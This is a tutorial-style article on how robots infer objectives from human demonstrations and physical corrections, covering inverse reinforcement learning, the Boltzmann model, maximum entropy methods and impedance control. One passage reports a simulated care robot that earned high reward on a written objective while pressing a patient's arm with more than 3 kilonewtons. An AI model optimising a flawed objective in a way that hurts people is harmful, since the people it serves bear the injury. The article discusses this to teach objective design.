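# Learning robot objectives from demonstrations and physical corrections

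## What is a robot's objective, and why infer it from people?

A robot's objective is the rule for judging whether one way of doing a task is better than another. Engineers can write that rule themselves or let the robot estimate it from what people do. Roboticists call the second approach inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for behaviour that does well on a given objective, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for an objective that would explain observed behaviour. A person can provide that behaviour by showing the robot the whole task or by pushing the robot while it works.

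A robot arm might have to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, with an open laptop under the shortest route and a person sitting nearby. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same scene. The robot might tilt the cup until the coffee spills, or it might do nothing wrong by any general standard but still carry the coffee higher above the table than this particular person likes.

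### The objective as a cost

The arm's trajectory is the sequence of positions it passes through on the way from shelf to table. For an arm with seven joints, each position is a list of seven angles. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as how close the cup came to the laptop. People judge a coffee delivery by features like this one rather than by joint angles.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give their cup-carrying robot three features. Effort is the sum of squared speeds along the path. Height is the sum of the cup's distances from the table at each moment. The laptop feature is zero while the cup stays outside an imaginary sphere around the laptop, and grows as the cup moves deeper into the sphere.

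Write Phi(trajectory) for the list of feature totals and theta for a list of weights, one per feature, which set how much each feature counts. The cost of a trajectory is then

C = theta · Phi(trajectory)

where the dot means: multiply each feature total by its weight, and add up the results. Lower is better. (Much of the literature uses reward, which is cost with the sign flipped.) Here are two paths with invented feature totals, and their costs for two different people. The first minds the laptop a good deal and effort somewhat less. The second cares only about effort.

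| Path | Effort | Height | Laptop | Cost with theta = (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Cost with theta = (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Around the laptop | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The first person wants the detour and the second wants the short way. The detour is better whenever the laptop's weight is more than half the weight on effort. Only the proportions between the weights affect this ranking, since doubling every weight doubles every cost. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only lists of weights whose squares add up to one, as they do in both columns above.

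Once the designer has fixed the features, theta is the only unknown. The set of objectives the robot can consider is its hypothesis space. With three features and a weight vector of length one, that space is the surface of a sphere. Each point represents one person's possible preferences, such as caring mostly about the laptop or wanting the cup kept low. The space can't represent a dislike of having hot coffee pass over one's lap, because none of the three features measures distance to the person. Designers also use neural networks and logical formulas instead of weighted sums. These give a larger or differently shaped hypothesis space, but the designer still chooses it.

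### Why the designer cannot simply write it down

Even with three features, choosing theta by hand can be hard, because it means stating exactly how much of one feature is worth how much of another. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, where a driver balances several wishes at once. Instead of setting the weights by hand, they modelled the expert as optimising a weighted sum of known features and learned the task by watching the expert.

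Experts also do badly when they write objectives by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed practitioners designing objectives under controlled conditions. The practitioners tuned their objectives to the quirks of one learning algorithm. They also tended to judge how good each single action was in each situation, while the algorithm optimises the total over the whole task. In the coffee example, a bonus for every moment the cup spends near the table makes holding it in the air there forever the best plan, even though the bonus looks sensible at any single moment.

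Language models can now draft these functions, and their drafts often beat human ones on benchmarks, but a written objective can still omit something important. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot earned at least 75% of the reward on the benchmark's written objective, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

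A careful designer could fix that case, since everybody agrees that a robot should not crush an arm. Homes are harder because what is missing from the objective differs from one home to the next. A household robot may need to know who owns an object, what it means to them, what they use it for and where they like it kept. *EgoAsk* (2026) counts all of this as personal knowledge for such a robot to acquire. For example, a chipped mug might be one that only its owner may touch. *Improving through Interaction*, a 2026 paper on robots that assist people socially, points out that developers cannot realistically design a system for each user. Losey and colleagues note that objectives differ between people and between tasks, and can even change from day to day for one person. Careful design mostly cannot solve this problem, because the information does not exist yet when the robot leaves the factory.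 The person using the robot will be the one who has it.

### What a demonstration shows, and what a push shows

In a demonstration, the person moves the robot through the complete task. They may steer it by remote control or guide its arm by hand while the motors only cancel gravity. In a physical correction, the person pushes, pulls or twists the robot while it carries out its own plan.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a way to compare demonstrations and physical corrections by treating every kind of human input as a choice from a set of options, often an unstated one. A person who gives a demonstration chooses among all the trajectories they could have produced. If they take the cup around the laptop and set it down on the table, they have passed up every route over the laptop and every route that ends somewhere else. This gives the robot evidence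 about the whole task at once, including where the cup belongs.

A person who pushes the robot has far fewer options than a person who gives a demonstration. Suppose the arm is heading over the laptop and the person shoves it sideways. The options are only the shoves they could have given at that moment. To compare them, the robot turns each one into a whole trajectory by smoothly bending its planned path through the new point while keeping both ends fixed. All of these trajectories end at the table, so the robot can learn from the shove that the laptop matters, but not whether the table was the right destination. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal, in which the demonstration rules out objectives that make reaching the goal bad and the correction does not.

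A physical correction is quicker to give than a full demonstration, and it comes at the point where the person thinks the robot's plan went wrong. But what the robot can infer from it depends on that plan. The same sideways push supports different conclusions depending on whether the arm was about to cross over the laptop or was already well clear of it.

Losey and colleagues describe older controllers as treating a person's push as a disturbance, so the arm yields safely and then returns to its original path once the person lets go. To learn from the correction, the robot has to treat the push as a sign that the objective behind that path was wrong.

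Intervention is the broader term and covers any takeover of a running robot by a person, whether by touch or by remote control. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* also counts pressing the emergency stop. Jeon and colleagues treat pressing the stop button as a choice between the trajectory the robot was going to execute and one that matches its motion so far and then stays still. This is real but coarse evidence, because the robot learns that the rest of its plan was worse than doing nothing, but not why.

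### Objective or policy

A robot can also copy people without inferring an objective. It learns a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes directly to what it does. The simplest way to learn a policy from people is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each situation the demonstrator faced.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts copying an expert with inferring the expert's objective, using the example of a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. If the robot copies the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular junction and can fail at a junction the expert never visited. If it infers the objective instead, it may learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can apply this to roads it has never seen.

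If the laptop is moved to the other end of the table, a robot with an objective recalculates the laptop feature for the new layout and plans again, with theta unchanged. A robot with a cloned policy has learned actions that suited the old layout, and it has little basis for choosing new ones unless the demonstrations included laptops in various places. Losey and colleagues give a similar example, in which an arm that a person has corrected to pass closer to one table also passes closer to a second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes another weakness of copying, which is that the policy's own small errors can lead the robot into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task."

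That is true of the right reward function, but behaviour never singles one out. In the coffee scene, a person who goes around the laptop could have any theta that puts enough weight on it, and those thetas would lead to different behaviour in many other scenes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) tests this. Copying the expert's policy directly into a new environment could produce meaningless behaviour. Planning there with an arbitrary objective that fitted the expert perfectly in the old environment also produced behaviour that had little to do with the expert's. Having an objective helps the robot in a changed scene only to the extent that it has narrowed down which objective the person has.

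The objective also takes more work to use, because somebody has to supply features or a way to learn them, and the robot has to plan. Cloning needs neither, which may be part of its appeal. According to Bıyık, engineers usually specialise today's generalist robot models, which are large policies trained on very big datasets, by collecting hundreds of demonstrations for each new task, mostly by remote control.

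### The Boltzmann model

To get from behaviour back to an objective, the robot needs some assumption about how people act on what they want. If people always chose the cheapest option, one clumsy demonstration could rule out the truth. The usual assumption is softer. Under the Boltzmann model, a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(−beta × its cost):

P(option) = exp(−beta × C(option)) / sum of exp(−beta × C) over all the options

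Beta, the rationality coefficient, is a number from zero upwards that sets how reliably the person is assumed to pick low-cost options. For the first person in the table, the detour costs 1.8 and the short way costs 2.8. If these are the only two paths and beta is 0, the person picks at random, 50% each. With beta at 1 they take the detour 73% of the time, and with beta at 3 they take it 95% of the time. As beta grows without limit, that share approaches 100%.

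Beta also determines how much the robot infers from what it sees. With beta at 1, the second person, who cares only about effort, would take the detour 27% of the time, so a robot that sees the detour should shift its odds towards the first kind of person by a factor of 2.7. With beta at 3 the factor is 20, and with beta at 0 the robot should learn nothing. What the robot learns from the same detour therefore depends on a number that the designer typically fixes in advance.

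This assumption about people comes from mathematical psychology, specifically Luce and Shepard's work on choices among a few distinct options. There are respectable arguments for it. For example, Jeon and colleagues derive it as the description that assumes the least about a person who, on average, gets within a fixed margin of the best option. These arguments don't establish that people choose trajectories this way, and in at least one simple test they did not.

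In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) showed people two equally good routes around an obstacle on a screen, one to the left and one to the right, and 47.5% chose the left. A different group saw two more routes added on the right, both close variants of the one already there. The Boltzmann model treats these as separate options, so its prediction for the left route fell to 23%, but 41% of people chose it. They seem to have treated the choice more as "left or right" than as four separate options. A robot arm's possible paths form a continuum in which nearly every path has close variants, so the model's error is hard to avoid there.

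*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that random error cannot explain all the ways people fall short of the best choice. For example, someone in a low chair who can only reach the underside of a robot's arm will push it upwards every time. A robot that relies on the Boltzmann model, which treats departures from the best choice as random, may well infer that the person likes their coffee carried high.

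## How does a robot infer an objective from demonstrations?

We assume for now that the Boltzmann model is right and that the robot measures everything this person cares about. The person has guided the arm from the shelf to the table, and the robot has to infer the weights from that one path. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume there are only three ways to carry the cup. Path A goes straight over the laptop, with a length of 1.0 and a laptop proximity of 0.8. Path B skirts the laptop, with a length of 1.3 and a proximity of 0.2. Path C swings wide of it, with a length of 1.8 and a proximity of 0.0. The person demonstrates path B.

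### Many objectives fit one path

Ng and Russell posed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), for behaviour that is optimal under some unknown objective. They worked out which objectives would make the behaviour optimal, but there are far too many to tell which one is correct. An objective with every weight at zero always qualifies, because it scores every path the same.

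Excluding zero weights still leaves many objectives that fit the demonstration. B scores better than A whenever the objective's weight on the laptop is more than half its weight on length, and better than C whenever the laptop weight is less than two and a half times the length weight. Every objective between these limits explains the demonstration perfectly. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to pick the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. This gives a single answer that a computer can find efficiently, but it is only a tie-break, because there is no particular reason why people's real preferences should be the ones that make their behaviour look most superior.

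### Matching features

Four years later Abbeel and Ng showed that a robot can do the job well with the wrong weights. Cost is theta times the feature totals, so if the robot's average feature totals equal the person's, its average cost equals theirs too, whatever theta is. If the totals are slightly apart, then

difference in average cost ≤ length of theta × distance between the two lists of average totals

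If theta has length one and the robot's feature totals are within 0.01 of the person's, the robot scores at most 0.01 lower than the person on the person's own objective, even if it never learns what that objective is.

Their algorithm looks for such behaviour by repeatedly guessing weights. Suppose it starts from path A. It finds the weights under which the person's path, B, beats A by the widest margin, which are about −0.45 for length and 0.89 for the laptop. The negative weight on length favours longer paths, and the best path under these weights is C. The next weights have to make B beat both A and C. The widest margin comes from weights of 0.71 each, under which A and C both cost 0.21 more than B. The best path is now B, so the features match and the search stops. The person's actual weights may well have been 0.6 and 0.8, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily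 recover the true objective.

The guarantee covers only the scene in which the robot matched the features. Suppose the laptop is moved so that the arm has two routes, one with features (1.0, 0.5) and one with (1.5, 0.1). With equal weights, the robot takes the first. The person, whose weights are 0.6 and 0.8, would have taken the second, though its cost under those weights is only slightly lower (0.98 against 1.00).

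It also depends on the cost being a weighted sum. If a person always uses a fourth path with features (1.4, 0.4), a robot that flips a coin each morning between A and C has the same average features, and so the same average cost under every possible theta. But half the time it carries the coffee straight over the laptop. Anyone who minds one close pass more than two distant ones would object, and no weighted sum of these two features can express that preference. Abbeel and Ng's method can return such mixtures, though they show that if the true objective is nearly a weighted sum, the extra loss stays in proportion to the largest error.

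In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) refined the margin by making it grow with the difference between the demonstration and the planner's path, measured, for example, by the number of places the planner's path visits that the demonstration does not. A path that differs from the demonstration by a centimetre cannot be much worse, so it makes little sense to require the demonstration to beat it by the same margin as a path straight over the laptop. Because real demonstrations are imperfect, they also let the demonstration fall short of the margin, with a penalty.

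To learn the weights, Ratliff and his co-authors run an ordinary path planner on the current costs, but lower the cost of straying from the demonstration. The planner therefore returns a path that has a low cost under the current weights and differs from what the teacher did. The algorithm raises the weights on features that this path has more of than the demonstration, lowers the others, and plans again. They tested it on route planning for outdoor robots. Two sets of demonstrations on the same map, one keeping to the road and the other keeping out of sight, produced different cost maps and different routes in a part of the map without demonstrations.

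### A probability for every objective

All of these methods end with one set of weights or one way of behaving, and the robot has no record of how many other objectives would have done as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the alternatives. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each objective before it has seen anything, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

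P(theta given the demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration given theta) × P(theta)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot computes the right-hand side for every theta and rescales the results to add up to one. The Boltzmann model supplies the first factor, the likelihood.

In this example, the robot starts with two hypotheses about theta, each with a probability of 50%. Under "short", theta is (1, 0), so only length counts. Under "laptop", theta is (0.6, 0.8). Beta is 5.

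| Path | Length | Laptop proximity | Cost, "short" | Probability, "short" | Cost, "laptop" | Probability, "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 0.13 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.80 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.29 |

The demonstration of B has a likelihood of 0.18 under "short" and 0.58 under "laptop". With equal priors, the probability of "laptop" rises from 50% to 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.18), or 76%. A second demonstration of B would raise it to 91%. If the person had demonstrated A instead, it would have dropped to 14%. With beta at 1, one demonstration of B would have raised it only to 53%.

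The remaining 24% probability, on "short", can change which route the robot takes. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the average objective has the smallest expected loss. Here the average weights are about 0.69 for length and 0.61 for the laptop. In the rearranged scene, with routes (1.0, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.1), a robot using those weights takes the shorter route, although the other is slightly better under "laptop", the likelier hypothesis. Taking the shorter route loses 0.02 if "laptop" is true and saves 0.5 if "short" is true.

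The prior can also encode what the designer knows. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one for problems in which most places are worth nothing and a few are worth a lot. They also show that when the expert's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable objective under a particular prior concentrated near zero. The algorithm's tie-break therefore amounts to an assumption about people's objectives.

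### Maximum entropy

Ramachandran and Amir applied the Boltzmann formula to one action at a time. Most later robotics work builds on a version that applies it to whole paths, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They started from the problem with the coin flip, which is that many mixtures of paths have the same average features as the demonstrations, and feature matching alone can't determine which to choose. They chose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one that still matches. Any other matching mixture would favour some paths over others without a basis in the features.

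The solution to that problem is the Boltzmann model, with beta absorbed into the weights. The robot then picks the theta that makes the demonstrations most probable, by starting somewhere and repeatedly moving uphill. The direction of each step, the gradient of the log-likelihood, is simple:

gradient = beta × (expected features − demonstrated features)

The expected features are the averages over all paths under the current theta. (The original formula has the opposite sign because it uses reward.) In the three-path example, if theta starts at "short", the expected length is 1.07 and the expected proximity to the laptop is 0.68. The person's path had a length of 1.3 and a proximity of 0.2, so it was 0.23 longer than expected and its proximity was 0.48 lower. The step therefore lowers the weight on length and raises the weight on proximity to the laptop. When actions have deterministic outcomes,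 every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum, and the expected and demonstrated features are equal there. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies.

With a single demonstration, the likelihood may have no maximum. The only mixture of A, B and C that averages exactly (1.3, 0.2) is B every time, and the probability the model gives B approaches one only as the weights grow without limit. In practice, the designer fixes the length of theta or penalises large weights.

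Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

A model that applied the Boltzmann formula at each junction got 77.3%, so treating paths as wholes gave a modest gain. Ziebart and his co-authors also argued that equally good routes should be equally likely, which the junction-by-junction model does not guarantee. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch, that model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The people in the left-or-right test from *LESS is More* did not choose equally good routes equally often.

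### The sum over every possible trajectory

In the example, the denominator of the Boltzmann fraction sums three terms, one for each path, so that the demonstration counts as a choice of B over the other two. Without this sum, the best-scoring objective would be whichever one gives B the lowest cost, and the all-zero objective gives every path a cost of zero. Dividing by the sum corrects this. The all-zero objective then gives each path a probability of one third, which is less than the 0.58 that B has under "laptop".

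For a real arm, the sum over trajectories has too many terms to compute. If each of seven joints can turn one way, turn the other way or stay still at each time step, then 20 steps allow more than 10^66 trajectories. The robot also needs a new sum for every theta it considers.

On a road map, many paths pass through the same places, so Ziebart and colleagues can avoid enumerating every path. They work backwards from the destination, computing for each place the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes from there to the destination. Each sum is built from those already computed for the places one step further on. The probability of a move is the fraction of the current place's sum that comes from routes beginning with that move. A second pass, forwards from the start, gives the expected number of visits to each place, and from these the expected features. The work grows with the number of places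 instead of the number of paths, and their map had about 300,000 road segments. An arm with 50 possible angles at each of seven joints has about 780 billion positions, which is too many for this method.

Bobu and colleagues replaced the full sum with a sample. They drew random weight vectors, used a trajectory optimiser to find a good path for each one, and summed over the resulting 1,500 trajectories. They say this has no theoretical justification but works well in practice. The choice of sample affects the answer. If C is left out of the three-path example, the demonstration of B raises the probability of "laptop" to 82% instead of 76%. Adding ten near-copies of A raises it to 92%, because the person then seems to have turned down ten short paths.

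A Bayesian robot must also sum over all possible objectives, and Bobu and colleagues describe this sum and the one over the person's options as doubly intractable. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the sum over objectives by taking a random walk through the space of objectives. Each step requires only the ratio between the probabilities of the current objective and a neighbouring one, and the sum over objectives cancels out of that ratio. The sum over the person's options does not cancel, because it changes with the objective, but their formula for the posterior treats it as a constant. In the three-path example, treating it as a constant would give "laptop" a probability of 86%.

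In 2016, Finn and colleagues introduced Guided Cost Learning, which improves its sampling as it learns the objective. It replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that assigns a cost, so nobody has to list the features by hand. To estimate the sum over trajectories, the robot draws trajectories from a policy whose probabilities it can compute, and divides each trajectory's term by the probability of drawing that trajectory. This technique, called importance sampling, works badly if the policy rarely produces the low-cost trajectories that dominate the sum. The method therefore repeatedly adjusts the network to lower the cost of the demonstrations and raise the cost of the sampled trajectories, improves the policy under the new cost, and samples again. The network can represent far more objectives than three weights can, so far more objectives will fit the same few demonstrations.

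The approach works at large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Robots don't have that many demonstrations of a task like carrying coffee. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, still fit a weighted sum of features with the maximum entropy method, although a language model can now help to choose the features. Other roboticists have moved to models that score how far a task has progressed from camera images. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) explains that inverse reinforcement learning infers why the demonstrator behaved as they did, while a progress model directly scores whether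 the task is advancing. A progress model's high score for getting the cup to the table may not reflect how this person feels about the laptop.

### What no number of demonstrations can settle

Rawat and Rust's survey covers economics as well as machine learning, because economists independently arrived at nearly the same equations. Economists tend to explain the randomness in a person's behaviour as good choices based on things the observer can't see, such as a sore shoulder, while roboticists treat it as small mistakes. Both fields still struggle with the amount of computation required, and with the fact that several objectives can explain the same behaviour even when plenty of it has been observed.

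More demonstrations remove some of the ambiguity if some of them are imperfect. A flawless person with the "laptop" weights demonstrates B every time, so the robot never learns more than that the laptop's weight is between 0.5 and 2.5 times the weight on length. A Boltzmann person with the same weights chooses A 13% of the time, B 58% and C 29%. From those three frequencies the robot can solve for beta × theta exactly, and gets (3, 4). This works only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, which is a strong assumption.

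Even then, the robot can't separate beta from the length of theta. A beta of 5 with a theta of (0.6, 0.8) predicts the same behaviour in every scene as a beta of 1 with a theta of (3, 4). This is harmless for a robot that plans with a single objective. It matters a little more for a robot that averages over several, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, because objectives with larger weights have more influence on the average. Giving every theta the same length by convention removes the ambiguity.

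Potential shaping is harder to spot. Suppose a rule subtracts one point for every centimetre the robot lifts the cup and adds one point for every centimetre it lowers it. Every path from the shelf to the table gains the same number of points, so adding this rule to "laptop" changes none of the probabilities in the table. More generally, one can assign any number to each position of the arm and subtract the change in that number at each step. The total is then the same for every path with the same start and end. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with the starting conditions, the workings of the environment and beta all fixed, the only changes to an objective that leave the predicted behaviour unchanged are potential shaping and changes in places where the person never goes.

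*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats shaping, like rescaling, as a difference that never changes the best policy and can be ignored. This is true as long as the robot's commands keep having the same effects. Suppose the robot has learned the shaping term as a penalty of one unit for each "up" command, which used to raise the cup by a centimetre, and a reward of one unit for each "down". Now it has to carry a full coffee pot, and each "up" raises the pot only half a centimetre, while each "down" still lowers it a full centimetre. Lifting the pot ten centimetres over an obstacle incurs a penalty of 20 units, and lowering it again earns back only 10. The robot starts to avoid lifting things, although the person never minded height.

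In the simplest case, demonstrations fail to determine a feature's weight because the feature never varies. If the laptop stood in a far corner during every demonstration, its proximity was zero on every path the arm could have taken, so the weight on proximity had no effect on the robot's predictions. A robot that would swerve to protect the laptop therefore predicts the same demonstrations as one that would carry coffee right over it. A thousand more demonstrations with the laptop in that corner would not help, but the two robots would behave differently as soon as the laptop was back in the middle.

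The remedy is to change the scene between demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the objective up to a constant, if the person follows the Boltzmann model in both. With the heavy coffee pot, the false penalty for lifting would show up because the person would still lift the pot over obstacles that the shaped objective favors going around.

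*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose which scene to ask about. The learner first collects demonstrations in each available scene in turn to get a rough estimate. It then requests the next demonstration in the scene where the person's behaviour would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain and that matter in the other scenes. In the paper's experiments, this gave an equally transferable objective with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. The coffee robot would ask for its second demonstration with the laptop moved instead of asking for B again.

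The theory assumes that the robot already has the right features and knows beta, although Villin and colleagues show that an imperfect expert adds an error proportional to the imperfection. Rearranging the table also doesn't help when the teacher is distracted. Merker and colleagues describe someone so busy keeping the cup upright that the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. A robot that sees only those paths can't tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or too occupied with the cup to control its distance from the laptop.

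## How does a robot learn from a push in the middle of a task?

The arm is halfway to the table with the coffee, 70 centimetres up, and the person wants it lower, so they push it down. If the robot treats the push only as a disturbance, the arm returns to 70 centimetres as soon as they let go.

### Yielding without learning

The usual controller behind this behaviour is impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985. It makes the arm act as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. In the simplified form that Losey and colleagues use, the motors apply

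torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned speed − actual speed)

where K is the stiffness and B the damping. Suppose the arm feels like a spring of 100 newtons per metre at the cup. Holding the cup 30 centimetres below the plan then takes a steady 30 newtons, about the weight of three kilograms, for the rest of the trip. The plan itself never changes, which makes sense if the push was an accident and the plan was right.

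One improvement is to let each push change the robot's planned path. In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) spread each push smoothly over the next stretch of the path, so that the spring pulls towards the changed path. Ten people tested this while holding the handle of a wrist exoskeleton, a motorised device that turned their wrist to steer a cursor round a circle. The circle had two obstacles on it that the robot did not avoid by itself. With impedance control alone, people applied an average torque of 4.64 newton-metres and were pushing 57.9% of the time. When their pushes also changed the planned path, these figures fell to 2.25 newton-metres and 20.8%. People hit the obstacles slightly more often and followed the circle slightly less closely, but neither difference was statistically significant with so few people.

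The bent stretch rejoins the old path after a fixed time, 1.25 seconds in this experiment. The push changes only that stretch of the path, not the objective the robot used to plan it. A push at one obstacle therefore doesn't help the robot avoid the next, and people had to steer it around both obstacles on every lap.

### The objective as a hidden part of the situation

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treat the push as evidence about theta. They argue that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something they don't want.

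They set this up as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The situation here is the arm's position and speed, which the robot can measure, and theta, which it can't. The robot tries to minimize the usual theta times the features, plus a second term that grows with the square of the person's force. Without this second term, a robot could do well by letting the person steer it through the whole task.

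The robot also needs a model of how theta leads to pushes. Bajcsy and her co-authors again use the Boltzmann model, in which a push is more probable when the total cost that follows from it is lower, assuming that the robot behaves ideally from the next moment on. Under this model, a person pushes as if the robot will understand immediately after one push. Someone who has used springy robots for years may expect the arm to come back, and so push harder or for longer than the model predicts.

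A full solution to this decision problem would give the robot the ideal response to every push. It could even have the robot move in a way that invites an informative push, but nobody can compute it in time. Losey and colleagues point out that solvers for problems with continuous quantities didn't reach exact solutions within a second even on a toy problem with a four-number state. The seven-jointed arm has 14 numbers for its positions and speeds, plus the weights, and it has to respond while the person's hand is still on it.

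The researchers therefore simplify the problem by having the robot plan as if it will learn the true theta at the next time step. This separates planning from estimation, because a robot that plans this way has no reason to experiment. It acts on its current estimate and updates that estimate whenever somebody pushes it, but it never moves just to gather information.

They also have the robot keep only the most probable theta, whereas Ramachandran and Amir kept a probability for every theta. And they replace policies with trajectories. The robot uses an optimiser to plan the best path for its current estimate of theta, then follows that path with an impedance controller. The arm therefore yields to a push exactly as before, but the robot treats the plan differently afterwards.

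### From a force to a path

The cost applies to whole trajectories, but the robot has measured only a force at one moment. To compare the two, Bajcsy and colleagues work out a trajectory that the person might have meant, using the deformation idea from the wrist experiment:

deformed path = planned path + mu × A⁻¹ × U

U is a list with one entry for each moment of the path. The entry for the present moment is the person's force, and the rest are zero. The number mu sets how far a given force moves the path. The matrix A links neighbouring points, and multiplying by its inverse spreads the push along the path.

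Suppose a robot plans a path of five points from the shelf to the table, with the two ends fixed and the three points between them at a height of 0.70 metres. A simple choice of A for these three points has 2 along its diagonal and −1 beside it, which penalises sudden changes in displacement from one point to the next. The middle column of its inverse is (0.5, 1, 0.5). If mu is 0.03 metres per newton, a downward push of 15 newtons at the middle point lowers that point by 0.45 metres and each neighbour by half as much.

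| Height in metres | Start | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Deformed path | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.00 |
| Moving only the pushed point | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

If the height feature is the average of the three middle points, it falls from 0.7 to 0.4 on the deformed path. If the robot moved only the pushed point, the average would fall to 0.55, which is half as large a change. The designer's choice of A therefore affects how much the robot learns from a push. The 2017 paper uses a matrix based on accelerations, and the later paper by Losey and colleagues uses one based on speeds. Neither paper tests whether people intended the resulting path.

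The robot also has to decide which forces count as pushes, because its arm also senses a force when it brushes against a cupboard. In the wrist experiment, Losey and O'Malley smoothed the force signal and ignored anything below a minimum. They also suggest rejecting a deformation that would take the arm through an obstacle or past its joint limits.

### The update rule

The robot now has two trajectories, its own plan and the deformed path, and it treats the deformed path as a noisy choice by the person. Under the Boltzmann model, with beta absorbed into the weights, its probability is proportional to

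exp(−C(deformed path) − lambda × distance²)

where the distance is the one between the two paths. It stands in for the person's effort, so large changes are less probable. As with demonstrations, the robot has to divide this by a sum over every path the person could have chosen, and that sum is out of reach for an arm.

Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the sum with Laplace's method, which replaces a complicated curve with a bell curve whose area has a simple formula. They centre the bell curve on the robot's planned path. Up to constant factors, this leaves

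P(deformed path) ≈ exp(C(planned path) − C(deformed path) − lambda × distance²)

The more the weights theta favour the deformed path over the planned one, the more probable they make the push. This approximation replaces the sum over trajectories with a comparison to the planned path alone. It is most accurate for weights close to the current estimate, because the planned path is optimal only under that estimate.

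It has a side effect. The logarithm of this probability is a straight line in theta, so larger weights in the right direction always look better, without limit. What stops them from growing is the prior, a bell curve around the robot's starting weights with variance alpha. The most probable theta balances the two, and finding it takes one line of calculus. After each push, the robot changes its weights to

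theta' = theta − alpha × (Phi(deformed) − Phi(planned))

(The papers write a plus sign because they use reward instead of cost.) If the deformed path has less of a feature than the plan, the weight on that feature goes up. In the example, the height feature fell by 0.3, so with alpha at 1, the height weight rises from 0 to 0.3 and the robot now penalizes height. Ziebart and colleagues' gradient for demonstrations has the same form, but it uses the average features over all paths instead of the features of the plan.

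Because alpha is the variance of the prior, a robot that is less sure of its starting weights learns more from each push. But the straight line means that, under this approximation, the robot's uncertainty never shrinks, so the hundredth push moves the weights as far as the same push would have if it had come first.

At each moment of contact, the robot measures the force, deforms the path, updates theta, plans again and moves on. Losey and colleagues have it replan from the original start of the task, although planning from the arm's present position would be quicker. If the plan always began wherever the person had pushed the arm, the spring would never pull back and the arm would feel limp. People use the spring's resistance to tell whether the robot still plans to do something else.

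Roboticists already knew this update rule from other methods. Coactive learning, in which a person slightly improves a robot's proposed path so that the robot does better on the next attempt, uses the same rule but changes one point instead of bending the path. The rule is also maximum margin planning without the margin, if the deformed path is treated as a new demonstration. Those methods were meant to improve the robot's next attempt, whereas here the robot changes how it finishes its current task. Coactive learning also supports a weaker interpretation of the rule, which assumes only that the person improved the path, even if it is still far from the best one.

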